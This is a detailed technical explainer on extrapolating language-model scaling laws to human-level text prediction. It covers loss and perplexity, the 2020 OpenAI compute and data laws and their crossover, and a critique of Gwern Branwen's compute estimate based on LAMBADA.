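# Extrapolating language-model scaling laws to human-level performance

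## Loss, benchmarks and what an extrapolation needs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its prediction error falls in a regular pattern as developers enlarge the model, give it more text and use more computation to train it. Researchers fit formulas, called scaling laws, to this pattern. Since 2020, several forecasters have extrapolated these laws beyond the largest models of their day to estimate the scale at which a model would match human performance. The estimate is usually an amount of computation, which a forecaster can convert into a cost or a date.

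### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that started this line of work, used a list of 50,257 tokens. Its 96 gigabytes of web text contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, so a token averaged about 0.7 of a word, or a little over four bytes. In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark.

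The training task is next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token on the list, and the training procedure then adjusts the model so that the token that actually follows would get a higher probability. The loss is the average, over a test text of T tokens, of the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(actual token | all tokens before it)

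The natural logarithm gives the loss in nats and the base-2 logarithm gives it in bits; one bit is 0.693 nats.

Suppose a model meets three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/9. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.10 and 1.50, and their average, the loss, is 1.10 nats. In base 2 they are 1.00, 1.58 and 2.17, with an average of 1.58 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is the same in either unit, since e^1.10 and 2^1.58 are both 3.0. A perplexity of 3.0 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among three equally likely tokens. Random guessing from 60,000 words has a perplexity of 60,000, or a loss of 11.0 nats.

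All these figures are per token, and that makes them awkward to set beside figures for people, who guess letters or words. With 1.41 tokens to a word, a perplexity of 3.0 per token is a perplexity of about 4.7 per word, though nothing about the model has changed. The way round this is an observation in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019): the information in a text is the same however one cuts it up. Dividing the total by the number of bytes gives the formula in *Byte Language Models* (2026):

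bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats ÷ 0.693)

At 4.2 bytes per token, the example's 1.58 bits per token equal 0.38 bits per byte, or per character in plain English.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) argues that bits per byte depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, although many papers describe the measure as independent of it. Bits per byte depends on how many tokens the tokeniser produces per byte and how many bits the model needs for each, and even untrained models score better with one tokenising method than with another. The conversion to bits per byte is still correct for a given model, but part of a small gap between two models may come from their tokenisers.

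### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. After "she opened the", several words are possible, and no amount of knowledge settles which one the writer chose. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, accordingly wrote the loss as a constant plus a shrinking term:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

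Here x is model size, amount of data or compute, and x₀ and α are fitted numbers. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the text's entropy, or inherent unpredictability. The other term is the reducible loss, the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer (the network design behind these models) with unlimited data could match the true probabilities exactly.

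The irreducible loss of language is hard to estimate. Henighan and colleagues fitted it for images and video, but found that even data from the largest language models of 2020 gave no meaningful estimate for text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) included a constant that "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimated the irreducible loss at 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits) on web text from August 2026, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats (0.38 to 0.48 bits). The perplexity of 3.0 in the example above is convenient for arithmetic, but as an average over ordinary web text it would lie at or below the bottom of this range, so it is probably out of reach for any real model.

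People are imperfect predictors too, so their loss must lie above this floor, and only experiments can measure how far. A model near the floor may still have much to gain. Henighan and colleagues found that image models kept improving at classifying pictures after their loss had nearly levelled off, and suggested that much of the meaning may lie in the last few bits of loss near the floor.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

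Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, and C is the training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple rule connects them:

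C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues derived the factor of 6 by counting operations. To make a prediction, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations per token. Computing how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N, for a total of 6N.

OpenAI's GPT-3 is the standard example because many later forecasts start from it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so C is 6 × 1.75×10¹¹ × 3×10¹¹, or about 3.1×10²³ FLOP. The rule leaves out the attention operation, which a transformer uses to relate each token to earlier ones. Brown and colleagues estimate that attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total compute in models like theirs. Papers from 2020 often state compute in petaflop-days instead. One petaflop-day is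 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP, and training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop-days.

The same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. A compute-optimal model has the N and D that give the lowest loss for its C, and curves of loss against compute normally show such models.

In its simplest form, without an irreducible part, that curve is a power law, L = (C₀/C)^α, with C₀ and α again fitted. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

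log L = α log C₀ − α log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On log-log axes, where each step along an axis is a multiplication, a power law therefore looks straight, and a forecaster can extend it with a ruler. Equal multiplications of compute buy equal percentage cuts in loss. For compute Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05, at which ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11% and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

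### LAMBADA, and how to put a test to a language model

Loss on web text is hard to interpret as ability, so forecasters also use downstream benchmarks, which test a task other than the next-token prediction used in training. LAMBADA's task is very close to next-token prediction, since it asks for the last word of a passage from a novel. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, chose the passages so that people can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. In one, the narrator sits in the cool grass under a tree with a breakfast of toast, fruit and cold water. The last sentence is "It almost made up for the lack of ___", and the answer is "coffee".

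The passages came from 5,325 unpublished novels, which were obscure enough that general knowledge would be of little help. Half of the novels provided training text and the other half provided the passages, each with at least 50 tokens of context before the final sentence. In the first round of filtering, a passage was discarded as too easy if any of four simple language models gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more.

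Paid workers on a crowdsourcing site did the remaining filtering. One person read each whole passage and tried to guess the missing word, and wrong guesses removed 84–86% of the passages. A second person had to guess it too, which removed another 6–7%. Then up to ten people saw only the last sentence, with three guesses each, and a single correct guess disqualified the passage, which removed a further 3–5%. About one passage in 25 remained, 10,022 in all, of which 5,153 form the test set.

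The resulting benchmark accepts only exact matches, so a sensible synonym counts as wrong. Almost half of the answers are names, and in more than 80% of passages the answer appears earlier in the text, so the test depends heavily on keeping track of who and what is in a scene. Two people in a row solved each passage, but human accuracy is still below 100%, because some of those guesses were lucky and a new reader would miss some passages. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) cites Chu and colleagues' estimate of 86%.

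A model's result on LAMBADA can be reported as accuracy, the share of passages where its top guess for the final word is right, or as perplexity on that word. Perplexity shows progress that accuracy misses. Two of the simple models that Paperno and colleagues tested had the same accuracy, 0.1%, but perplexities of 3,125 and 768.

Results also depend on the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains some, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments. Neither method changes the model's parameters. The difference matters a good deal on LAMBADA, because nothing in a zero-shot prompt shows that the passage must end after one more word, so the model also assigns probability to longer continuations that are good English. Brown and colleagues therefore showed GPT-3 short fill-in-the-blank examples, such as a sentence in which Alice visits her friend, with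 a blank for the name Bob. This format raised GPT-3's accuracy by ten points and lowered that of the smallest model by almost twenty, so a trend line through the same models is much steeper with the fill-in-the-blank examples than without them. Brown and colleagues thought one-shot testing (a single example), or sometimes zero-shot, was the fairest comparison with people, though few-shot scores were often higher.

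### The four parts of an extrapolation

An extrapolation to human level needs a curve of loss against compute, a rule that turns loss into a score, a human threshold, and an assumption about whether the curve keeps its slope. An error in any one of these can change the compute estimate by orders of magnitude. The curve's exponent is small, meaning that loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest error in loss becomes an enormous error in compute.

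The curve itself is most sensitive to the fitted exponent. If the exponent is 0.04 instead of 0.05, halving the loss takes 34 million times the compute instead of one million. Few fits can rule out a difference of that size over a long extrapolation.

The rule for converting loss to a benchmark score is often a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from chance level to a ceiling. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this assumes average loss alone is enough to predict the score and that the relation has this shape. The evidence on the first assumption is mixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that loss and capability correspond as long as the training data stay the same, while *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with identical loss that differ substantially on tasks. On the second, *Revisiting the Scaling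 Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that sudden jumps in some scores complicate any single link between loss and accuracy, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that even in the best case the relation is only roughly linear after a suitable transformation of the loss. If one plausible rule puts the human score at a loss of 1.6 nats and another puts it at 1.4, the compute needed to reach it differs by a factor of about 14. A forecaster can avoid converting loss to score by stating the human threshold as a loss, but the forecast then doesn't predict performance on any particular task.

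The measured human threshold depends on who the people are, what they read and how the experimenter scores them. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on other kinds of text differs from its loss on its training text by a roughly constant amount. A threshold measured on novels therefore needs a correction before it can be compared with a loss curve measured on web pages. Setting the threshold loss 20% too low multiplies the estimated compute needed to reach it by 87.

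The extrapolation also needs a slope, which may flatten as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data, though they noted that the line must flatten before it reaches zero loss. GPT-3 extended the trend by two orders of magnitude with little or no departure. Hoffmann and colleagues, with more of their runs at larger sizes, saw slight curvature. How much this matters depends on the irreducible loss. For a model with a loss of 2.0 nats and a current slope of 0.05, reaching a human threshold of 1.5 nats takes about 300 times the current compute if the line stays straight. With the same current slope, it takes about 1,000 times if the irreducible loss is 1.0 and about 47,000 times if it is 1.4. If the irreducible loss is above 1.5, no amount of compute is enough.

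## OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws and the point where they contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020, four months before GPT-3 appeared. Their paper gives separate laws for model size, data and compute, and extrapolations to human level usually start from the compute law. But if extended far enough, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The scale at which this happens is called the crossover point, and the paper placed it at about three times the compute used to train GPT-3.

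### The training runs

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. Most runs updated the parameters 250,000 times, using a batch of about 524,000 tokens each time. That comes to 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the full dataset.

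"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" leaves the tables that represent each token and its position as a list of numbers out of the parameter count, N. Models with different numbers of layers followed different trends when N included those tables, but nearly all of them followed a single trend once the tables were excluded. The shape of the network made little difference to the loss when N was counted this way. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones.

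The trends hold over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little more than two in data. The location of the crossover depends on extrapolating the data trend, which was measured over the narrowest range.

### The three laws

With the loss in nats per token and C in petaflop-days, the laws are:

L(N) = (8.8×10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4×10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1×10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

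Each large constant is the scale at which the formula gives a loss of 1 nat. The constants depend on the tokeniser, so they have no fundamental meaning.

L(N) is the loss of a model with N parameters trained on ample data until it practically stops improving. It gives 2.30 nats for 1.5 billion parameters. L(D) is the lowest loss a large model can reach with only D distinct training tokens. To measure it, Kaplan and colleagues trained the same design, with about 700 million parameters, on subsets of WebText2 and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. L(D) gives 2.82 nats for 1 billion tokens. L(C) is the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, assuming the best model size and ample data.

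The raw results gave the compute law an exponent of 0.057, but the runs all used the same batch size, which wasted some compute. The researchers estimated how much compute each run would have needed with very small batches. This correction lowered the exponent to 0.050, and they recommended using the corrected law for predictions.

None of the laws follows from a theory. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without a theory it was difficult to know when to trust the laws, which is a serious caveat for anyone who extrapolates them by several orders of magnitude. The power law for compute has continued to describe measured results. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found an approximate power law for ordinary next-token models over the range of compute it tested.

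### A million times the compute for half the loss

At an exponent of 0.050, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, so halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. It would take 190,000 times the compute at the raw exponent of 0.057, and 1.9 million times at the 0.048 that Henighan and colleagues reported for the GPT-3 models. If nothing else is in short supply, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times the parameters or, separately, about 1,500 times the data.

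The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), describes this as "extreme diminishing returns". If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, as Ord does, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists seldom deal with powers above three, and Ord thinks they would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew this steeply. Graphs with logarithmic axes make the relation look better than it is, because the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude and the loss axis only about half of one. Ord thinks better algorithms help only a little. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they cut the compute needed by about a factor of three each year, but this lowers the compute required at every point on the curve without changing the exponent.

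Ord's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion about quality depends on his measure of accuracy, which treats a loss of zero as perfection. If the irreducible loss is 1.0 nat, a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 nats raises Ord's accuracy by only a third but removes half of the error that any model could remove. Kaplan and colleagues made a related point in 2020 with a thought experiment. Adding random tokens to every training text would raise the loss by a constant amount, because no model can predict them. The distance from that noise floor would be a better measure of performance than the loss itself, and even a small reduction in that distance might be a large improvement in quality.

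Small reductions in loss also add up over a passage. If the loss falls by 0.1 nats per token, the model assigns a typical 100-token passage about 22,000 times the probability it did before.

Whether such gains turn into useful abilities is an empirical question. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a smooth fall in loss could conceal qualitative changes, just as smooth economic growth does not reveal the particular technologies behind it. GPT-3 provided some evidence for this a few months later, when Brown and colleagues found that lower loss went with better results across a broad range of language tasks. Readers also became worse at telling the models' news articles from human ones as the models grew.

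In Ord's own example, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times that of GPT-3. By the compute law, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19%, but Ord describes both steps as very perceptible leaps. He also accepts that the practical and financial value of a model may grow much faster than its loss falls. His argument is therefore strongest as a warning about cost. If a human threshold lies well below the loss of current models, reaching it by scale alone will be very expensive, whatever the resulting model can do.

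### How the compute law outruns the data

The contradiction comes from the way a compute-optimal developer divides a budget between model size and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best division was approximately:

N = 1.3×10⁹ × C^0.73

D = 2×10¹⁰ × C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Larger models learn more from each token, so a developer with enough compute to train for longer does better to train a larger model instead. Compute-optimal training stops when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Compared with stopping at 2% above that level, this reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large and 65% less compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the allocation seems odd at first because the exponents show loss falling faster with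 data than with model size. Those exponents, however, describe models that train until they stop improving.

Brown and colleagues followed this advice for GPT-3. One of their smaller models, with 2.7 billion parameters, took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier Facebook model with 355 million. It processed 300 billion tokens in training, compared with 2 trillion for RoBERTa-Large.

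The next step is to ask what loss the data law allows for this slowly growing amount of text. A training run cannot contain more distinct tokens than it processes. The most favourable case is a single pass, in which every token is new, so D in the formula above is also the largest possible number of distinct tokens. Substituting it into the data law gives a lower limit on the loss at each level of compute:

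L(D) = (5.4×10¹³ ÷ (2×10¹⁰ × C^0.27))^0.095 ≈ 2.12 × C^−0.026

The compute law, written in the same way, is:

L(C) ≈ 2.66 × C^−0.050

The predicted loss starts above the limit but falls almost twice as fast, so it must eventually drop below the limit. The values below come from putting four levels of compute into these formulas.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss predicted by the compute law (nats) | Lowest loss allowed by the data law (nats) |
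|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.33 nats with 830 billion tokens, but under the data law no model trained on that much text can get below 1.49 nats. At least one of the laws, or the rule for dividing the budget, must fail before that point.

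Kaplan and colleagues reached the same conclusion by considering overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not help with new text. Limiting overfitting requires about 3.5 times as much data for every tenfold increase in compute, but compute-optimal training uses less than twice as much. Overfitting would therefore become a problem even if no training text were repeated.

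### Where the crossover lies

The paper estimates that the crossover occurs at about 10⁴ petaflop-days (8.6×10²³ FLOP), 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. These figures are heavily rounded. The formulas above give a quarter of a trillion tokens at the crossover instead of a trillion, and a run with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens would take about 7×10⁴ petaflop-days by the C ≈ 6ND rule.

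Kaplan and colleagues warned that their numbers for the crossover could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction, because when two lines have similar slopes, a small change in either slope moves their crossing a long way. Changing the exponent for model size by 5% either way, with the other constants held fixed, moves the crossing to anywhere between 3,500 and 53,000 petaflop-days. A slightly different formula for data growth elsewhere in the paper puts it at about 100,000. GPT-3, which was trained with 3,640 petaflop-days of compute, could therefore have been at the crossover or well short of it.

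That the laws cross is more certain than where they cross, since any two straight lines with different slopes meet somewhere. Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in models that generate small images, even after subtracting the irreducible loss from both laws, so the crossing does not result from leaving that loss out of the formulas.

Kaplan and colleagues offered two interpretations. The cautious one was that their laws stop working at or before the crossover. The more speculative one was that a model at this point has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. If the loss levels off there, no model could reach a human threshold below that figure, however much compute it used.

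Later evidence counts against this reading. At the paper's 4.3 characters per token, 1.7 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per character. The upper end of the 2026 estimate by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues is lower, at 0.48 bits per byte. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different web datasets, but it suggests that models still had something to learn beyond the crossover.

### Why the curve should bend

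In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues proposed a different explanation, in which the crossover marks a change in what limits the model. They compared the data law with learning curves, which show how a model's loss falls as it processes more tokens. During a first pass through the data, a learning curve must stay above the data law, because the data law gives the lowest loss possible for the number of tokens seen so far. A small model's curve stays far above it, and larger models' curves come closer.

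A small model learns only part of what it could from each token. Its developer could recover some of the rest by repeating the text, but it takes less compute to train a larger model that learns more the first time. This is why compute-optimal developers put most of their compute into model size, and why the compute law falls so steeply. But once a model learns nearly everything useful from a token on first seeing it, a larger model cannot learn much more from the same text. The compute law has no term for this limit, so a forecaster who extends it past the crossover implicitly assumes that the model learns more from its tokens than they contain.

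On this account, the curve of loss against compute bends near the crossover and then follows the data law, so the loss falls more slowly as compute grows. Further progress requires new text. A second pass through the same text would not help, because the model would already have learned what was there on the first pass.

Henighan and colleagues called this a plausible hypothesis and said they did not know for certain how the contradiction resolves. Their detailed evidence came from images of 8×8 and 16×16 pixels. For language, they could only compare GPT-3's learning curves with the data law from the earlier paper, whose models had trained on somewhat different text and read half as many tokens at a time. They estimated the resulting error at about 2% of the loss, which corresponds to a 50% error in compute when the exponent is 0.05.

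If the hypothesis was right, the supply of text would soon matter a great deal. The datasets that Brown and colleagues assembled for GPT-3 contained 499 billion tokens. The training run used roughly 240 billion distinct tokens, repeating some sources and leaving more than half of the largest source unused. The estimated crossover point of a trillion tokens was twice the size of the entire collection.

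An early sign of a bend appears in DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which reports that the loss of its models followed a nearly straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but that the much larger Gopher deviated noticeably from it. The paper suggests that Gopher may have trained for too short a time, or that the power law itself may have been failing at that scale. The result also varied with the test text. The line appeared to hold for a collection of books but was far off for a set of texts used to test summarisation. This is weak evidence for a crossover, because a model trained on too few tokens for its size would deviate from the line whether or not the best possible curve had bent.

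### Two ways to extend the curve

Forecasters using the 2020 papers could either ignore the crossover and extend the compute law, with its exponent of 0.050, or follow that law to about 10⁴ petaflop-days and then switch to the data law.

Switching requires a further assumption about how developers divide their compute afterwards. If they keep to the old division, data continues to grow slowly and the exponent drops to 0.026. But Henighan and colleagues expected the balance between model size and data to change, and developers would have an obvious reason to change it once data became the limit. A formula in which Kaplan and colleagues combined the two gives an idea of the effect:

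L(N, D) = ((8.8×10¹³ ÷ N)^0.8 + 5.4×10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095

The first term in the outer brackets is the error from limited model size, and the second is the error from limited data. For a single pass over the data, with C ≈ 6ND, the loss is lowest when the two terms shrink at the same rate. Model size then grows as C^0.56 and data as C^0.44, and the loss falls as about C^−0.042.

Lowering the loss from 1.68 nats at the crossover to 1.40 nats takes about 38 times the compute if the original law continues, about 75 times if developers rebalance towards data, and more than 1,000 times if they do not.

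On the evidence of 2020, extending the compute law unchanged was hard to justify, because it required a model to reach a lower loss than the data law from the same paper allowed. Switching to the data law at the crossover was more consistent, but the steepest version of the resulting slowdown assumed that developers would keep training on too little data even after data had become the constraint. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow as fast as model size, which meant the old division of compute was wrong well below the crossover too.

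## Gwern Branwen's estimate from LAMBADA and next-token loss

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, estimated in 2020 that training a model to predict text as well as a person would take about 2.2 million times the compute used to train GPT-3, or 7×10²⁹ FLOP. The calculation is in a footnote to his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which argues that simple neural networks become more intelligent as developers enlarge them and train them on more data. Branwen presented the number tentatively, introducing the last step of the calculation with the words "If we irresponsibly extrapolate".

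The estimate grew out of a question on the internet forum LessWrong, *Where is human level on text prediction*. The discussion was about whether predicting internet text as well as a person does would require human-level general intelligence. If it did and the scaling trends continued, one of the next few GPT models might have that intelligence. But if GPT-3 already predicted text better than people, the idea was wrong, because GPT-3 plainly lacked general intelligence.

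### The search for a human score

Branwen needed a test with perplexity scores for both people and GPT models, and there were very few. He found no human score for OpenAI's web text or for the Penn Tree Bank, an older collection on which GPT-3 scored 20.5. For the One Billion Word benchmark, he found a human perplexity of 12, against 43 for GPT-2, but he called the human figure "highly extrapolated". That benchmark also shuffles its sentences, which removes the wider context. Brown and colleagues did not test GPT-3 on it because the training data contained much of the benchmark.

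That left LAMBADA, on which GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6. GPT-3 had 3.00 zero-shot and 1.92 with 15 examples in the prompt. The human figure came from OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that announced GPT-2. Its table of results gives human perplexity on LAMBADA as "~1–2" and human accuracy as "95%+", and lists the human score as unknown for the other five tests measured in perplexity or bits per character.

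The post gives no source for either number, and Branwen could not find one. He thought OpenAI might have guessed from how LAMBADA was made, since two people had to guess each word before it entered the dataset. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) also says the figure is probably "an educated guess". The way the dataset was made cannot confirm the figure, because perplexity depends on the probability a reader gives the right word, and Paperno and colleagues asked readers only for guesses.

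The range is also too wide to show how GPT-3 compares with people. GPT-3's few-shot perplexity of 1.92 falls within the range, so by OpenAI's figures it could have been slightly better than people or much worse. Branwen's best guess was that GPT-3 had "somewhere around twice the absolute error of a human".

### From twice the error to 2.2 million times the compute

The next step was to move from LAMBADA to ordinary text. Brown and colleagues had plotted the loss of their models against training compute and fitted a curve, which Branwen used in this form, with C in petaflop-days:

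L(C) = 2.57 × C^−0.048

GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days give a loss of 1.73. Branwen assumed that people would have half of that, or about 0.86, and asked what multiple x of GPT-3's compute would bring the curve down to it:

2.57 × (3,640x)^−0.048 = 0.86

3,640x = (2.57 ÷ 0.86)^(1 ÷ 0.048) ≈ 8.0×10⁹

x ≈ 2.2×10⁶

The total of 8.0 billion petaflop-days is about 7×10²⁹ FLOP. The algebra is correct, but the answer is very sensitive to the inputs. Half of GPT-3's loss is closer to 0.867 than to 0.86, and using 0.867 lowers x to 1.9 million. If the human loss were 10% higher than Branwen assumed, the compute needed would fall by a factor of seven.

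### Two dates, 2027 and 2038

Branwen turned the multiple into a date in two ways. The first assumed that the compute in the largest training runs would keep doubling every 3.4 months, as it had in the preceding years. He counted 22 doublings, which take 6.3 years, and arrived at 2027. A factor of 2.2 million is actually 21 doublings, which would make the date about three months earlier. Branwen himself had little confidence in this date. He remarked that most people expected the trend to break down soon, and that predictions like this one were a good reason to expect that.

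His second method started from the cost of training GPT-3, which he put at about $5 million. A run 2.2 million times as large would have cost roughly $10 trillion in 2020. Hernandez and Brown estimated that better hardware and algorithms together halved the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance every 16 months. At that rate, the price would fall to about $1 billion after 18 years, so Branwen's estimate was 2038.

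The first date is when the largest run would reach the required compute if spending kept rising fast enough to sustain the trend, and the second is when the same result would cost $1 billion. The cost method puts the price of that result in 2027 at about $260 billion, far more than any developer has spent on training a single model. The $1 billion budget is arbitrary, and a developer willing to spend $10 billion could afford the run in 2033.

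Both methods assume the factor of 2.2 million is correct, but that factor has much larger problems than the estimated rate at which computing gets cheaper.

### What "twice the error" could mean

LAMBADA results are reported as perplexities, but Branwen halved a loss. Halving a perplexity subtracts 0.69 nats from the loss, whatever the loss was before. If people have half of GPT-3's perplexity, for example 1.5 on LAMBADA against GPT-3's 3.0, the equivalent step on general text lowers the loss from 1.73 to 1.04 nats. On the fitted curve, reaching that loss takes about 42,000 times GPT-3's compute, or 1.3×10²⁸ FLOP, about one-fiftieth of Branwen's figure.

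Branwen's footnote confuses perplexity with loss. It describes GPT-3's 1.73 as a perplexity and infers a human value of about 0.86. These numbers make sense only as losses, because perplexity cannot be lower than 1, the score of a reader who predicts every word correctly and with complete certainty.

If the comparison is between losses, the ratio depends heavily on where human perplexity falls in OpenAI's range. GPT-3's zero-shot perplexity of 3.00 is a loss of 1.10 nats, which is twice the human loss if human perplexity is about 1.7. The table below changes only the human perplexity and the GPT-3 score. It otherwise follows Branwen's method, including the assumption that the ratio on LAMBADA also holds for general text.

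| Human perplexity on LAMBADA | Multiple of GPT-3's compute, from its zero-shot score | Multiple of GPT-3's compute, from its few-shot score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15,000 | None, since GPT-3 already scores better |
| 1.7 | 4 million | 70 |
| 1.5 | 1 billion | 20,000 |
| 1.2 | 2×10¹⁶ | 3×10¹¹ |

All four human values lie within the published range of 1 to 2, but the answers run from no extra compute to 20 quadrillion times as much. When Branwen first made the estimate on LessWrong, he suggested that the human value was much closer to 1 than to 2. If so, GPT-3's loss was several times the human loss, and his method would have given a number far larger than 2.2 million.

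### Bits and nats in the same comparison

Branwen makes a different slip in the main text of the essay, where he writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73. The first number is in bits, because he read a perplexity of about 10 from a graph and took its base-2 logarithm. The second comes from the fitted curve, which is almost certainly in nats, because its constants (2.57 and 0.048) are close to those of the compute law that Kaplan and colleagues had published in nats a few months earlier (2.66 and 0.050).

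GPT-2's loss confirms this. A perplexity of 10 is 2.30 nats, or 3.3 bits, and Kaplan and colleagues' law for model size also gives 2.30 nats for a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. If the fitted curve were in bits, it would predict a loss of about 2.1 bits for a model with GPT-2's compute, well below 3.3.

In consistent units, the loss fell by a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73 nats. The error does not change the factor of 2.2 million, because both ends of that calculation come from the same curve, but it does change an argument Branwen based on the comparison. He asked what a further cut of about 30% might bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from a cut of about 50%. According to the curve, the further cut would take a thousand times GPT-3's compute and bring the loss to 1.24 nats. That is about the same reduction as from GPT-2 to GPT-3, though the mixed units made it look much smaller.

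Reaching 0.86 nats per token would then take a fall in loss about one and a half times as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. At 4.3 characters per token, 0.86 nats per token is 0.20 nats per character. The lower end of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' 2026 estimate of the irreducible loss of web text is 0.26 nats per byte. The comparison is loose because the texts and tokenisers differ, but it suggests that even a perfect model could not reach Branwen's human threshold.

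Branwen's essay also contains a much higher estimate of human loss. In explaining why prediction should lead to understanding, he writes that people can achieve about 0.7 bits per character, which is 2.1 nats per token at the same 4.3 characters per token. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats would already be better. The two estimates are based on different texts, and he calls the numbers in the second passage illustrative, but the first estimate puts human loss below GPT-3's and the second puts it above.

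### Finnveden's objections

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) asked what AI developers could do with computers a trillion times faster, and also discussed Branwen's estimate. In a footnote, he quoted objections by Lukas Finnveden, who has also made a longer extrapolation from GPT-3's benchmark scores. Finnveden noted that the human score had no source, and raised two other objections to the method.

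One was that Branwen took the gap from LAMBADA but the rate of progress from general text, although models were improving much faster on LAMBADA. The published scores support this. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the zero-shot loss on LAMBADA fell by about half, from 2.15 to 1.10 nats, while the loss on general text fell by a quarter. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2. If the LAMBADA loss kept falling at the same rate, halving it again would take about 80 times GPT-3's compute instead of 2.2 million times.

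A rate calculated from two models is weak evidence, especially since GPT-2 and GPT-3 had different training data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, whereas about 16% of the text that GPT-3 processed in training came from collections of books. The books may have helped GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which is made from novels. Still, Branwen's calculation is flawed because it takes the human gap from LAMBADA but not the slope. If LAMBADA represents general text well enough to supply the gap, it should arguably supply the slope too.

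Finnveden also objected that Branwen had not adjusted for the crossover between OpenAI's compute law and its data law. Branwen knew about the crossover and wrote of the curve continuing for "another 3 orders or so of compute" before reaching it. But Kaplan and colleagues had put it at about three times GPT-3's compute, and Branwen's target is 800,000 times the compute at the crossover. Under their rule for dividing compute, a run of that size would process about 9 trillion tokens, and the lowest loss their data law allows for that much text is 1.18 nats.

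If the loss follows the data law after the crossover and developers keep the old division of compute, reaching 0.86 nats takes about 100,000 times more compute than Branwen's estimate of 7×10²⁹ FLOP. If they shift compute towards data, it takes about seven times more than he estimated.

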